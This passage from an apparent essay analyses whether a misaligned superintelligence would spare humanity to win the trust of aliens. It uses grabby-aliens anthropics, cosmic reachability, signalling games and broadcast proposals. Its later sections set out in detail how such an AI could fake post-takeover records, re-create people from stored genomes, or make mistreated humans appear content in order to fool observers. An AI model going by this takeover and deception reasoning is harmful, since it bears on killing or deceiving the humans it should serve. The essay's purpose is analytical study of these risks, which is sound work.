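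Hanson and colleagues implicitly used SSA and still concluded that grabby aliens are common. Cook got a different answer because he let the maximum lifetime of habitable planets vary. The evidence favored shorter lifetimes, so he didn't need a deadline set by grabby aliens to explain why humans appeared so early. When he gave more weight to long-lived planets, the chance of being alone dropped to around 58%. Someone certain that such planets can support advanced life should expect grabby aliens.

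Hanson replied that once there is a deadline, the extra lifetime of those planets no longer helps them. Cook answers that a deadline removes only the time after it. Suppose planets became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and grabby civilizations fill space at 20 billion. A long-lived planet then has 15 billion years to produce a civilization, about three times as long as Earth took. With six hard steps, it is 3⁶, or 729, times as likely to succeed, so being on a short-lived planet is still surprising.

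In one of his simplified calculations with seven hard steps, a maximum lifetime of 10 billion years fitted the evidence about ten thousand times better than one of a trillion years, even though the trillion-year case included thousands of grabby civilizations imposing a deadline. This seems a good answer to Hanson, though it would be weaker if planets elsewhere became habitable only at about the time Earth did.

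That leaves the choice between SIA and SSA, and both have problems. SIA lets you conclude, largely from the fact that you exist, that the universe is almost certainly crowded. SSA's answer depends on which observers you compare yourself with, which is the problem Barta raised about the original model. When Cook widened the comparison group to include everyone living inside grabby civilizations, assuming that there would be a great many of them, the chance of being alone under the middle assumptions rose from 85% to 89%. He prefers to ask how one should bet, given that one's choices may be correlated with those of copies elsewhere, but that question belongs with the acausal reasons set aside at the start.

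There is no obvious reason to expect a misaligned AI to adopt SIA. If it used SSA, it could reasonably think it would probably never meet aliens, though a 15% chance is still far higher than the one-in-a-million figure used earlier to illustrate when keeping humans alive would be worthwhile.

### Civilizations that nobody can reach

Even if other civilizations exist, the expansion of the universe puts most of them permanently out of reach. Gravity holds galaxies together in groups, but the space between groups is stretching at an accelerating rate. In the standard cosmological model, the distances between groups will eventually double every 12 billion years. Even a ship traveling at almost the speed of light would fall further behind a sufficiently distant galaxy.

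Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could reach any galaxy that is currently within 16.5 billion light years. This region, which he calls the affectable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those in the observable universe. About three of them become unreachable every year. After roughly 150 billion years, a civilization starting from here could reach only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, the small cluster that includes the Milky Way.

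At half the speed of light, the reachable radius halves, so the number of reachable galaxies falls to an eighth, or about 2.5 billion. But if an AI from Earth and an alien civilization both set out now at that speed, they can eventually meet as long as their home galaxies are no more than 16.5 billion light years apart.

How much this limit matters depends on how common civilizations are. If there were one for every million galaxies, as in the previous section's example, about 20,000 would start within that distance, and the nearest would be less than a billion light years away. The limit would then make almost no difference to whether an AI met anyone. If there were only one other civilization in the observable universe, the chance that it started close enough would be under 5%, so an AI could correctly believe that it existed and still have little reason to prepare to meet it.

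Encounters that could affect Earth face a tighter limit. Once a probe has travelled more than halfway to the edge of the affectable universe, the expansion of space prevents any message it sends from ever reaching home. News of anything aliens did to the AI's outposts beyond that point would never reach Earth.

All these distances depend on cosmic expansion continuing to accelerate. Ord notes that the standard model has a lot of support, but some evidence casts doubt on it. If the acceleration stopped, the limits might disappear, and patience would matter more.

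### Observers who are already here

If aliens are already near Earth, no one has to travel. This would also solve the timing problem, because they could punish an AI that killed people in its first years.

According to the zoo hypothesis, aliens know about Earth and deliberately leave it alone. Magnus Vinding uses the phrase "silent cosmic rulers" for a more powerful version, in which aliens already control our region of space and stay out of sight. Some of the open letters to future AIs warn that such observers evidently tolerate biological life, since it is still here, but might not tolerate a machine that exterminated it and used up the planet for its own goals.

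Turchin thinks that even the possibility that alien AIs are watching gives an AI a reason to behave well. He also discusses the "Weak Alpha Omega Theorem", which a LessWrong user called Darklight proposed in 2017. Darklight argued that because there is some chance that a benevolent superintelligence (roughly, one that respects its creators' values) already dominates the universe, an AI with conflicting goals would be wasting its time.

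Sandberg and colleagues' objection to universal explanations also applies to the zoo hypothesis. If many independent civilizations know about Earth, all of them have to keep quiet, and a single careless or curious one would break the silence. A single ruling civilization could enforce the silence, but it would have to have arrived early, defeated or absorbed every rival, and kept to one policy for perhaps billions of years. Telescopes can't do much to test the zoo hypothesis. Sandberg and colleagues allow for the possibility that aliens are systematically impossible to recognise, which makes the empty sky weaker evidence that people are alone but gives no positive reason to think that anyone is watching.

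Suppose observers are already nearby. The threat of punishment would save people only if the observers were willing to punish an AI that kills humans and to leave alone one that doesn't. The history of life on Earth is weak evidence for observers of that kind. They would have watched mass extinctions, plagues and wars without doing anything noticeable. This counts against observers who step in to prevent suffering or the loss of species in general, but not against observers who would act only to stop the extinction of an intelligent species, which hasn't happened yet. We would also see the same history if the observers were only collecting data or didn't exist. The survival of life shows at most that any observers haven't chosen to destroy it.

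Observers already nearby would most likely intervene for reasons that have little to do with people. An AI that dismantled planets and launched probes in every direction would threaten their territory, or whatever they were trying to preserve, whether or not it kept a few billion humans comfortable. Sparing people would gain the AI nothing if the observers would let any AI expand, and if they would stop any AI that expanded, sparing people would help only if the AI also stayed at home. The threat of intervention therefore gives an expanding AI a reason to spare people only if it believes in observers who would let it have the galaxy provided that it left humanity alone. Such observers are possible, but nothing we know about Earth suggests this kind in particular.

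The observers might be hostile. Naudé describes the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu. Under this hypothesis, no civilization can be sure of another's intentions, and a weak one may suddenly become strong, so the safest policy is to hide and to destroy any civilization that reveals its position. Naudé models this as a game in which Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and an alien civilization that hears the signal can reply, stay silent or strike. The aliens gain only by striking, so they strike, and Earth does best to keep quiet.

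This result follows directly from payoffs in which the aliens gain nothing from trade or information and lose nothing by striking, although Naudé acknowledges elsewhere that an attack could reveal the attacker's position. If a peaceful reply has some value, or an attack some risk, striking may no longer be the best choice. Earth's survival is also evidence against nearby hunters who destroy every planet they find with life on it, though it is weaker evidence against hunters who attack only when a species becomes dangerous.

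An AI that took the dark forest hypothesis seriously would want to avoid attention, and it might see people as a liability because they broadcast signals. It could shut down their transmitters without killing them, but its fear of aliens would give it no reason to treat them well.

Turchin sees a similar danger in the Weak Alpha Omega Theorem. An AI might accept the reasoning and conclude that the superintelligence in charge of the universe is itself a rogue. It would then try to please a ruler that had no objection to an AI killing its creators. The theorem gives an AI a reason to guess what the local ruler wants, but this helps people only if the AI guesses that the ruler wants them alive.

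An AI that was unsure could search for observers before doing anything irreversible, but finding none would leave the question partly open. Naudé mentions the suggestion that advanced aliens might compress their messages so thoroughly that outsiders couldn't tell them from noise. The AI would probably worry less about being watched as it explored more of the solar system and the nearby stars without finding observers, and any protection that worry gave people would weaken too.

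## Treatment of humans as evidence of good conduct

Suppose that nobody is watching Earth, and that an AI from here first meets aliens hundreds of millions of years from now, when each side holds perhaps a million galaxies. They could trade, agree on a border or fight. An agreement is of little use to either side unless the other will keep it, and they have no past dealings with each other to judge by. Each therefore wants to know how the other behaves when nothing can stop it. The AI's treatment of humans is one clear example, because it once had complete power over them.

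The good-conduct argument works only if aliens would reward an AI for using its power over humans with restraint, perhaps by trading with it more freely, using fewer resources to guard their border with it, or waiting longer before attacking.

### The main versions

*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023), an open letter by the economist James Miller with Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller, gives several versions of this argument. *Epistle to the Successor* is a reworking of that letter. The letter's main claim concerns prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Two parties can escape such a dilemma if each has good enough reason to trust the other. Miller and his co-authors suggest that an AI's good treatment of people might give biological aliens that reason,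 and that even a small chance of meeting such aliens would make this worthwhile.

Another argument in the letter is that an AI that kills people and takes what they own may lose some of the benefits of trade, because other powerful AIs may doubt that it will respect their property. The historical support for this is limited. European empires seized land from indigenous peoples on several continents and went on making commercial treaties with each other, because they didn't regard the people they had dispossessed as owners of equal standing. Aliens might see humans the same way and still be willing to trade with the AI.

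People could also serve as ambassadors to biological aliens, as evidence that the AI respects biological life. They would have to travel with the AI's frontier or be born there, and the aliens would have to believe that these people could speak freely.

A more cautious version of the argument treats keeping humans alive as a hedge. The AI cannot know whether it will meet an alien AI that is still loyal to its makers. A loyal AI might see one that had killed its makers as a danger to other AIs' makers too, and might attack it or exclude it from alliances. Sparing people would waste a small amount of resources if the AI never met a loyal AI, but killing them could not be undone if it did. The hedge can work even if most aliens are indifferent, as long as the others care enough and few would think worse of the AI for sparing people.

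*Game Theory Effect of Potential Alien Civilizations on AI*, a forum essay, argues that the best evidence of trust between two kinds of mind is a long period in which they lived together without destroying each other. It adds that nobody can build such a record quickly, and that killing or enslaving the other side resets it to zero. The essay concedes that its reasoning would not apply to an AI with an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips. The reasoning may still apply, however, because a paperclip maximizer must survive to make paperclips and could value a good reputation for that reason. Such an AI could start building its record on the first day for purely selfish reasons, so the record's length would not show why the AI had behaved well.

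### What a cheap act can tell an observer

Economists and political scientists have studied this problem as signalling. A separating signal is an act that trustworthy agents find worthwhile and untrustworthy ones do not, so observers can use it to tell them apart. Whether sparing humanity is such a signal depends on what each kind of AI would give up by doing so and what it would gain by being trusted.

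Here is an example with invented numbers. A reliable AI keeps a treaty for as long as its partner does, while a treacherous AI breaks it when doing so gains it the most. A misaligned AI could be either type, because an AI with no concern for people might still keep its word to an equal. The aliens initially think the two types equally likely. They would gain 50 units from a treaty with a reliable AI and lose 150 from one with a treacherous AI, so they will sign only if they are at least 75% sure that the AI is reliable. The treaty is worth 100 to a reliable AI but only 60 to a treacherous one, which gains from its betrayal but then loses the trade. Both types would give up the same amount by sparing humans.

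| Cost of sparing humans | Reliable AI | Treacherous AI | Effect of finding living humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Kills them | Kills them | None, because aliens never find any |
| 80 | Spares them | Kills them | The aliens are certain that the AI is reliable, and they sign |
| 0.001 | Spares them | Spares them a third of the time | The aliens are 75% sure, and they sign once in 60,000 meetings |

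If an AI gives up 80 to spare people, a reliable one comes out 20 ahead and a treacherous one ends up 20 behind. Sparing people benefits only the reliable AI if the amount given up is between 60 and 100.

In the bottom row, if the aliens always signed when they found living humans, both types of AI would give up 0.001 to spare them. The aliens would then learn nothing from finding living humans, so their confidence would stay at 50% and they would refuse to sign. But if they always refused, neither type would spare anyone. At best, sparing people leads to a balance between these outcomes. Treacherous AIs spare people just often enough to leave the aliens undecided, and the aliens sign just often enough (0.001/60 of the time) that a treacherous AI gains nothing on average. A reliable AI's average net gain is then two thirds of what it gave up. In this range, the trust an AI can gain by sparing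 people is proportional to what it gives up, so giving up 0.001 gains it almost none.

The example also assumes that reliable AIs gain more from being trusted than treacherous ones do. If a treacherous AI could seize 150 units by betraying the aliens, it would give up as much to gain their trust as a reliable AI would, so a sacrifice of the same size for both could not distinguish them. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) similarly concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

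The good-conduct argument is considerably stronger if the aliens begin 80% sure that a stranger is reliable. They would then sign a treaty even with an AI they knew nothing about, because their expected gain is 10 units. If they also treat the killing of one's creators as a bad sign, both types of AI will accept a loss of 0.001 to keep humans alive. Because both types do this, the aliens still learn nothing from the humans' survival, but an AI that had killed its creators would lose the treaty.

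I think this is the best case for the argument, because it works even when sparing people takes very few resources. Its weakness is that another outcome is also stable under the same numbers. In that outcome, the aliens ignore how an AI treated its creators and sign agreements with everyone, so the AI gains nothing by sparing people. Which outcome occurs depends on the custom the aliens happen to follow.

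### Paying more

One reply is that the AI could treat people generously instead of merely letting them live. A billionaire who gives away a few dollars shows very little generosity compared with one who gives away half of their fortune. Similarly, an AI that let humanity flourish across many star systems would give stronger evidence of good conduct than one that left people a single planet.

A gift to humanity would have to be very large to show that an AI is reliable. Suppose the AI holds a million galaxies with 100 million stars each, and a treaty with its neighbour is worth 1% of that, or 10,000 galaxies. With the proportions in the earlier example, a gift would separate reliable AIs from treacherous ones only if the AI gave up more than 6,000 galaxies. Leaving people the solar system would mean giving up one star in a hundred trillion. Most people who find the good-conduct argument plausible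 do so because a superintelligence would give up so little by sparing humanity, but this also makes sparing humanity poor evidence of good conduct. An AI would probably make so small a sacrifice, and a treacherous AI would be just as willing to make it as a reliable one.

An AI willing to give up thousands of galaxies for its reputation could also give them to the aliens instead of to humans, and the aliens would presumably prefer that.

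An AI that left people alive and armed during the early period, when they could still stop it, would be taking a real risk. Taking that risk is much closer to Kydd's idea of reassurance than giving up stars would be. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, relay the argument that well-meaning states should be able to find signals "costly enough to be credible, but not too costly to risk sending". Sparing people while they are dangerous may be credible enough, but an AI that valued its survival would be reluctant to do it. If it waited until people were harmless, sparing them would no longer be risky, and most of the evidence of its good conduct would be lost.

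Aliens might also take living humans as a sign that an AI is patient. An AI that cares mainly about the near future gains little from a treaty it will sign in half a billion years, so it has less reason to use resources to keep people alive now. Patient agents generally have more reason to keep long agreements, because they put more weight on the trade they would lose by cheating. But an AI that had crossed hundreds of millions of light years would already have shown considerable patience, and a patient AI may still be treacherous if it is waiting for the best moment to strike.

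Some critics deny that an AI's treatment of humans would show how it would treat aliens. Among people, kindness to the weak and honesty towards equals tend to go together because both draw on the same emotions and habits. An AI may have no such emotions. It could, without inconsistency, keep every treaty with powers that can retaliate and kill anyone who can't. This objection seems right when the AI and the aliens expect to remain equal. If the aliens fear that the AI will become much stronger than they are, they need to know how it treats the weak. But if they are already weak, the AI has less to gain from their trust. The evidence therefore matters most in a fairly narrow case, where the aliens are strong enough now to be worth pleasing but unsure whether they will stay that way.

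### Who would be judging

How aliens interpret the AI's record also depends on what kind of beings they are. Biological aliens have the most obvious reason to care, since they could easily picture themselves in humanity's place. Miller's letter adds that some might be distant relatives. If simple life began on one planet and spread to several others, including Earth, aliens descended from it might resent the extermination of their kin. But such relatives would have to come from our part of the galaxy, and the grabby aliens model puts the nearest expanding civilization hundreds of millions of light years away.

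Even biological aliens might not take humanity's side. People who hear a story about a created species overthrowing its makers usually want to know how the makers behaved, and they often cheer when slaves overthrow cruel masters. Humans trained their AIs, tested them and switched them off at will. Aliens who learned this might think the AI had good reason to rebel, though they could still object to its killing billions of people who had no part in building it.

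*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence: Reasons Not to Preserve Humanity*, a point-by-point answer to Miller's letter, argues that advanced aliens will probably be AIs themselves. Some of these might be loyal to the species that made them, and the hedge depends on AIs of this kind. A loyal AI would ask whether an AI from Earth endangered its makers, and would be alarmed to learn that humanity was dead. It might also have inherited some concern for strangers, if its makers had any.

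The answer to Miller suggests that the AI would do better to find and ally with other machines that had escaped their makers. It also argues that a few thousand people in a space habitat would provide every benefit the letter describes, much as conserving sloths doesn't require a billion of them. Whether this is right depends on what the aliens judging the AI want to know. A few thousand people would satisfy them if they asked only whether the species had survived. But if they asked how the AI treated the billions of weaker beings who were alive when it took power, a few thousand captives would be evidence against the AI.

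An alien AI that had killed its own makers would probably learn least from humanity's fate. It knows from its own case that an AI can kill its makers and still be willing to keep treaties, so it has no reason to think worse of another AI for doing the same. It might even distrust an AI that kept its makers alive, suspecting that the makers still influenced it. Some writers hope that misaligned AIs would spare their creators anyway, to show each other that they don't betray partners. That again requires a shared custom, and AIs that had already killed their makers would have little interest in upholding one that condemned them.

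Misaligned AIs built by other species may be the most common audience. The good-conduct argument matters only if humans have built a misaligned superintelligence, which would be some evidence that alignment is hard for every species. The more often other species also failed, the fewer loyal AIs there are to impress. Sparing people can still be a useful hedge, because if loyal AIs make up a tenth of all possible neighbours, they still provide a tenth of the incentive. The incentive disappears only if as many neighbours would penalise the AI for sparing people as would reward it. I don't see why many would penalise it, so the net effect on its reputation is probably positive but very small.

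Aliens might also approve of how the AI treated people without letting it affect their decisions. States sometimes object to how other states treat animals. Australia has opposed Japanese whaling and complained about the treatment of its exported livestock in Indonesian slaughterhouses, but it remains a major trading partner of both countries. No government decides whether to trust another to keep a border treaty by looking at how it treats farm animals. If humans matter to alien powers about as much as farm animals matter to states, an AI that treated humans cruelly might face a protest and perhaps have to make a small concession.

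Long before it meets any aliens, the AI could have an audience in its own copies. Miller points out that an AI cannot fully control copies around distant stars, because its orders travel no faster than light, and that some copies may develop goals of their own. By sparing its creators, the AI might help establish a rule among its descendants that agents do not destroy whoever made them. The reply to Miller's letter argues for enforcement instead, with ships arriving at each star system on a regular schedule to put down any rebellion. The AI could use both methods, but its copies would know exactly why it had spared people, and a copy strong enough to overthrow it would have little reason to follow its example.

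### Norms among advanced civilizations

Several of these arguments depend on many civilizations sharing a custom. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers how such customs might arise. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have the preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale, which could include galaxy-spanning civilizations, simulators or gods. Much of the paper falls outside the causal argument because it concerns simulators, other universes and minds that influence each other by prediction alone.

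The causal argument is that a young civilization beyond the host's reach today may later come into physical contact with it. Where members of the host deal with each other, norms could develop among them as they have among people, from the rules of social clubs to the Geneva Conventions. The newcomer would then have a prudential reason to respect those norms, because the consequences for it would depend on whether it did. Other members would not welcome a quarrelsome superintelligence, but a cooperative one could be a valuable trading partner and help keep order among them.

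Bostrom comes closest to the good-conduct argument when he suggests that the norms might cover the path a civilization takes as well as where it ends up, including "local outcomes along the way". What an AI did on Earth would be one of those outcomes, so the norms could include one against killing one's creators. But Bostrom says little about what the norms would contain, and he doesn't claim that any of them protects the species that build AIs. He also warns that an exclusive focus on human welfare might be objectionable from the host's point of view. Someone would still have to show that advanced civilizations are likely to adopt a norm against killing one's creators.

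Bostrom is more definite about appetite for resources. Most people would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred, because people can have enough. A paperclip maximizer would value the two options equally, and it would always want its neighbours' galaxies as well. He suggests that the host might prefer humans to solve alignment if failures tend to produce AIs like this, with competing and insatiable goals. But if failures everywhere produced AIs with the same goal, and most of the host consisted of such AIs, the host might welcome another one. Sparing one planet would not change much in either case. The neighbours would worry about what the AI still wanted, and a paperclip maximizer would want just as many galaxies if it kept its creators alive.

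Norms also need enforcement, and distance makes that hard. If civilizations are several hundred million light years apart, news of a violation takes several hundred million years to travel from one to the next. An AI in the grabby aliens model would border on perhaps a dozen others, and it might meet most of them before they could tell each other how it had behaved. A norm could still work if each civilization punished offenders independently, but each would have to fight on behalf of a species that was already dead. Bostrom thinks it far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains any aliens. He is confident that a cosmic host exists mainly because of simulations, an enormous or infinite universe and other possibilities that cannot support a purely causal argument.

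### Telling aliens the rule in advance

If the outcome depends on which custom aliens follow, people could try to propose one. In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (November 2025), Miller and Turchin suggested broadcasting a message into space while humans still control the transmitters. The message would mainly warn aliens never to run code or build machines from instructions sent from Earth, in case a misaligned AI had sent them. It would also state that aliens should treat an AI better if it has treated its creators well, and that humans will do the same for any AI the aliens create.

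The broadcast is meant to slightly raise the expected penalty for killing people. The message travels at the speed of light, so the AI can never overtake it or call it back. The AI knows about the broadcast from its training data, because people have made it public. It can't be sure that nobody received the message, or that those who did will ignore the rule. The proposed target is the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, partly because the AI would have to wait about five million years for light to make the round trip before it could conclude that nobody there had heard. That would cover the whole period in which people could be a threat.

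*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), an earlier forum post, proposed something much harsher. Humanity would announce that if it ever built an aligned AI, that AI would fight any alien AI not aligned with its makers. It would also fight aligned AIs whose makers had heard the announcement and refused to make the same commitment, because they would benefit from the protection without contributing to it. If enough civilizations joined, a misaligned AI from Earth would expect to meet enemies, and it might change its goals to give people some of what they wanted.

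The post estimates how much the AI would give up. The volume of an expanding sphere grows with the cube of its age, so if strength in war is proportional to territory, an AI that has been expanding for time t has odds of t³ to u³ against one that has been expanding for time u. Against a rival half its age, an AI from Earth would have odds of 8 to 1, which leaves a one in nine chance of losing everything. It would have good reason to offer people something to remove that risk, if the rival would otherwise attack and the offer would satisfy it.

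Both proposals have met practical objections. According to the earlier post itself, Earth's radio signals fade into noise after a few hundred light years with current technology. A commenter on *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* asked what size of target in Andromeda a $50 million budget could reach, and how large a receiver the aliens would need. Those who replied gave no calculation but suggested that advanced aliens would have larger receivers, perhaps as big as hypothetical structures built around whole stars. The commenter also asked whether physicists had ever decoded CosmicOS, an artificial language designed for such messages, without help. A defender of the proposal knew of no test.

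Others have objected that aliens capable of punishing a superintelligence would already know about misaligned AI and wouldn't need a warning. Defenders answer that the broadcast is meant to influence the AI on Earth. They compare it to a victim shouting the attacker's name out of a window, which might make the attacker hesitate even if the street is empty. But the broadcast would do little to deter an AI that could tell it was unlikely to reach anyone. On the estimates in the previous section, an AI that planned to expand would see only about a 0.4% chance of another civilization in the Milky Way, and it would have similar doubts about Andromeda. The aliens it expected to meet would be too far away for the message to reach them in readable form.

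Some commenters also feared that a strong signal would invite an attack. Miller and Turchin reply that anyone able to harm Earth has probably already detected signs of life in its atmosphere. They argue that the message would discourage a takeover by slowing the AI's later expansion, but one commenter thought it might make the AI hurry instead. Under the harsher proposal, a misaligned alien AI might also receive the message, and humanity would then have declared war on a much stronger power and made later compromise harder. Critics add that a sensible AI might refuse on principle to give in to threats, since giving in encourages more of them.

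Reciprocity also gives aliens less reason to follow the rule than it seems to. Humans offer to judge alien AIs by the same standard, but they cannot do so if a misaligned AI has taken over Earth. Aliens who punished that AI would get nothing from humanity in return. They would have to follow the rule because they cared about the victims, or because they learned something useful from the AI's conduct.

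The second of these motives tends to undermine itself. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*, a study of relations between states, models a government that must decide how strongly to reward another's good behaviour. The more reliably it does so, the more reason hostile states have to behave well, and the less their good behaviour reveals about their intentions. Similarly, if a broadcast persuaded every AI to spare its creators, aliens could learn almost nothing from the fact that an AI had done so. They would still have some reason to shun any AI that hadn't, as long as enough other aliens did the same.

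## Whether aliens could check how humans were treated

Aliens can reward an AI for sparing people, or shun it for killing them, only if they can find out which it did. They might learn about Earth from light and radio waves that left before the AI took over, from records the AI gives them, from people it brings to the meeting, or by inspecting the Solar System themselves. The AI can't tamper with the old light and radio waves, but they show only what happened before it took over, and it controls nearly all the evidence of how it behaved afterwards.

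### Light from before the takeover

Nothing overtakes light, so signals from Earth stay ahead of the AI's ships. Light reaches a place d light years away in d years. An AI expanding at speed v gets there in d × c/v years, where c is the speed of light. Ignoring cosmic expansion, a signal that leaves Earth with the ships arrives before them by

d(c/v − 1) years

Under the grabby aliens model, an AI from Earth would meet aliens hundreds of millions of light years away. Traveling 500 million light years at half the speed of light would take the AI a billion years, and a light-speed signal sent when it departed would arrive 500 million years before it. The signal would arrive about 170 million years ahead of an AI traveling at three quarters of the speed of light, and 5 million years ahead of one traveling at 99%.

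The aliens could study such a signal for as long as they liked, but they would have very little time to catch it. People have transmitted by radio since 1895, so if an AI took over today, every broadcast from before the takeover would pass any given point within about 130 years. By the time the AI's ships reached the aliens, those broadcasts would be 500 million light years past them, and a request for distant outposts to listen could never catch up. The aliens would need to have been recording signals from Earth before they knew that people mattered. They might have had some reason to, since Earth's atmosphere has been rich in oxygen for hundreds of millions of years, which could have suggested that the planet had life.

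Aliens would also need enormous receivers. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculated how far away current or upcoming instruments could detect present-day Earth. For radio, it assumed an hour's observation with an array of 197 dishes, with the combined area of a single dish about 200 metres across. For city lights and air pollution, it assumed 300 hours with a planned six-metre space telescope. Range grows in proportion to the receiver's diameter, so these results can easily be scaled up to estimate the receiver needed at 500 million light years.

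| Sign of human activity | Range in the study | Receiver needed at 500 million light years |
|---|---|---|
| Radar for studying planets and asteroids | 12,000 light years | 8,500 km across |
| Transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 light years | 1.6 million km across |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution | 5.7 light years | about 500,000 km across |
| Leakage from mobile phone networks | 4 light years | 25 million km across |
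| City lights | 0.036 light years | about 80 million km across |

The phone figure is based on *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (2023), which modelled how phone masts would look from nearby stars. Detecting that leakage from 500 million light years away would take a telescope with a collecting area about a million times the surface of the Earth. Watching for a year instead of an hour would cut the area roughly a hundredfold. These figures are optimistic because they leave out cosmic expansion and the gas between galaxies, which can blur narrow radio signals.

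Human astronomers are far from being able to do this. *Constraints on extragalactic transmitters via Breakthrough Listen* (2022) gives the minimum power a transmitter in a distant galaxy would have needed for one search for alien signals to detect it. In a group of galaxies about 370 million light years away, a transmitter would have needed an effective power of at least 5.4 × 10²⁴ watts. That is about 270 billion times the effective power of the radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, the strongest radio transmitter ever built.

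A civilization with a million galaxies could presumably build any receiver in the table, and the one for radar would be smaller than the Earth. But the Arecibo radar covered only about a hundred-millionth of the sky at a time and transmitted for about 2% of the year, so almost all distant observers would have been outside its beam.

Reading a signal is much harder than detecting it. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, calculated that a one-square-kilometre receiver could detect Arecibo's radar from 200,000 light years away if the radar sent a nearly pure tone. If it spread the same power over a wide band, as a fast data stream does, the range would fall to 4.5 light years. Aliens could detect a faint transmitter by observing for longer, but they couldn't recover the message because noise would obscure the individual bits.

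Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate that the same receiver could pick up ordinary phone and television traffic from at most 0.03 light years away. To follow that traffic from 500 million light years away, aliens would need a receiver at least 19 billion kilometres across, about twice the width of Neptune's orbit. They would also have no obvious reason to point it at Earth during the one century that mattered.

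Without the content, aliens would have to guess what was happening on Earth. Nitrogen dioxide levels have fallen by a factor of two or three since 1980, mostly because engines and power stations became cleaner, but a distant astronomer might take this for the collapse of an industrial society. Sheikh and colleagues point out that rapid changes in Earth's atmosphere could look like reckless industrialization or a deliberate project to remake the planet.

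Even if the aliens had a perfect recording of Earth up to the takeover, they wouldn't know what the AI did to humans afterward. They would know that the AI had creators, so it couldn't pretend otherwise, and something about what those creators were like.

### Evidence the AI controls

Light that leaves Earth after the takeover also outruns the AI's ships. If the AI took a billion years to reach aliens 500 million light years away, they would be seeing Earth as it was halfway through that journey when it arrived. They might already have seen the takeover. A good enough telescope could pick up a war, or every city going dark in the same week. But an AI that expected to be watched could leave the lights and transmitters running, or block the view completely by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors.

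Light from the most recent 500 million years would not yet have reached the aliens. If the AI had kept people alive for nearly the whole journey and killed them shortly before the meeting, the aliens would not see the killings until almost 500 million years after signing a treaty. The AI would have to worry about that unless it planned to break the treaty sooner.

Records are easier to fake because the AI writes them, but it doesn't know what the aliens saw. If its account of the twenty-first century contradicted their observations, they would stop believing the rest. The safest false record would therefore be accurate up to the takeover and invented after that. The aliens could check the invented part only against light from after the takeover, which the AI would have controlled.

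The aliens could also send inspectors to the Solar System. At half the speed of light, inspectors leaving from 500 million light years away would take a billion years to arrive, and their report would take another 500 million to come back. The timing formula now favours the AI, because it could radio a warning home as soon as the inspectors set out. Whatever part of it was in the Solar System would then have 500 million years to prepare.

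Aliens could examine some traces of humanity only by visiting the solar system. Sheikh and colleagues mention plastic particles in soil and oceans, and radioactive isotopes that nuclear tests left in layers of sediment. There are also landing craft on the Moon. All of these date from before the takeover, so, like the old light, they would not show how the AI treated humans afterwards. An AI could fake later remains, such as the ruins and graveyards of a civilization that had flourished for millions of years. If it had taken the planets apart for materials, there would be nothing to dig up.

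The two Voyager spacecraft are leaving the Solar System and may stay intact for billions of years. They move at about 17 kilometres per second or less, so in 500 million years each would travel less than 30,000 light years. They also left too early to carry any information about the AI.

Inspection would be more useful once the aliens had met the AI. The AI could let them live permanently alongside a human population at the border and see how the humans were treated. This would show them how the AI behaves when it knows a powerful neighbour is watching, but that is not what they would most want to know.

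### Survivors, copies and captives

Living people seem harder to fake than documents, but an AI that had kept the necessary information could kill everyone and make new people shortly before meeting aliens. Miller and his co-authors suggest in their letter that aliens might be able to tell these people from survivors, because they had received signals from Earth or are watching it now.

Signals from before the takeover wouldn't help aliens much. They could show what people were like in 2026, but an AI that re-created people from stored genomes could match that description exactly. Descendants of real survivors might match it less well, because a human population left to itself for five hundred million years, about as long as fish have existed, would either die out or evolve into something else. If the AI had prevented this by controlling reproduction, its people would look just like new copies.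 Aliens who compared the two groups with an old recording could easily mistake the copies for the survivors' descendants.

Miller's other suggestion, continuous observation, is better because it would settle the question. But it requires aliens who are already close by, and they would not need to examine survivors because they would have seen what happened.

The people themselves couldn't settle how humans had been treated either. Anyone alive at the meeting would have been born hundreds of millions of years after the takeover, unless the AI had stopped people from ageing or kept some in storage. They would know only the history the AI had taught them, so they could sincerely but wrongly tell the aliens that it had always looked after humanity.

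An AI might also keep people alive in misery and make them appear content. It could punish them for complaining or alter their brains so that they smiled whatever they felt. People would find this hard to detect in each other. Aliens would not know at first what a contented human looks like, and the AI would probably be their main source on that too.

At least one defender of the good-conduct argument has admitted that verification is one of its weaker points. If evidence of good treatment is easy to fake, the AI may find it easier to kill people and invent the evidence than to keep them alive. Aliens who expect this will stop asking for evidence, and then the AI gains nothing by sparing anyone. The defender's best answer is that an AI that had spared its creators would want to make this easy to check, perhaps by welcoming observers and building durable records, though an AI that was faking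 the evidence would build durable records too.

Even a small chance that the aliens would detect a forgery could give the AI a reason to spare people. In the example from the previous section, the AI gives up 0.001 units by sparing people and gains at least 60 from a treaty. Suppose the aliens will sign with any stranger unless they learn that it killed its creators. Killing people and covering it up then benefits the AI only if the chance of exposure is less than one in 60,000, even if the forgery itself uses no resources. An AI that knew nothing about the aliens' telescopes or archives might not be confident that the chance was that low.

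This makes the argument work only if the AI loses little by sparing people and aliens trust strangers by default. If people could still switch the AI off, killing them might be worth far more to it than 0.001, and it would accept a much larger risk of exposure. Aliens would also need to be far better at checking if they began suspicious and wanted to see a sacrifice large enough to distinguish reliable AIs from treacherous ones. A treacherous AI would not give up 80 units for a treaty worth 60, but it would gain by faking the sacrifice whenever it had a reasonable chance of going undetected.

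### Inspecting the AI itself

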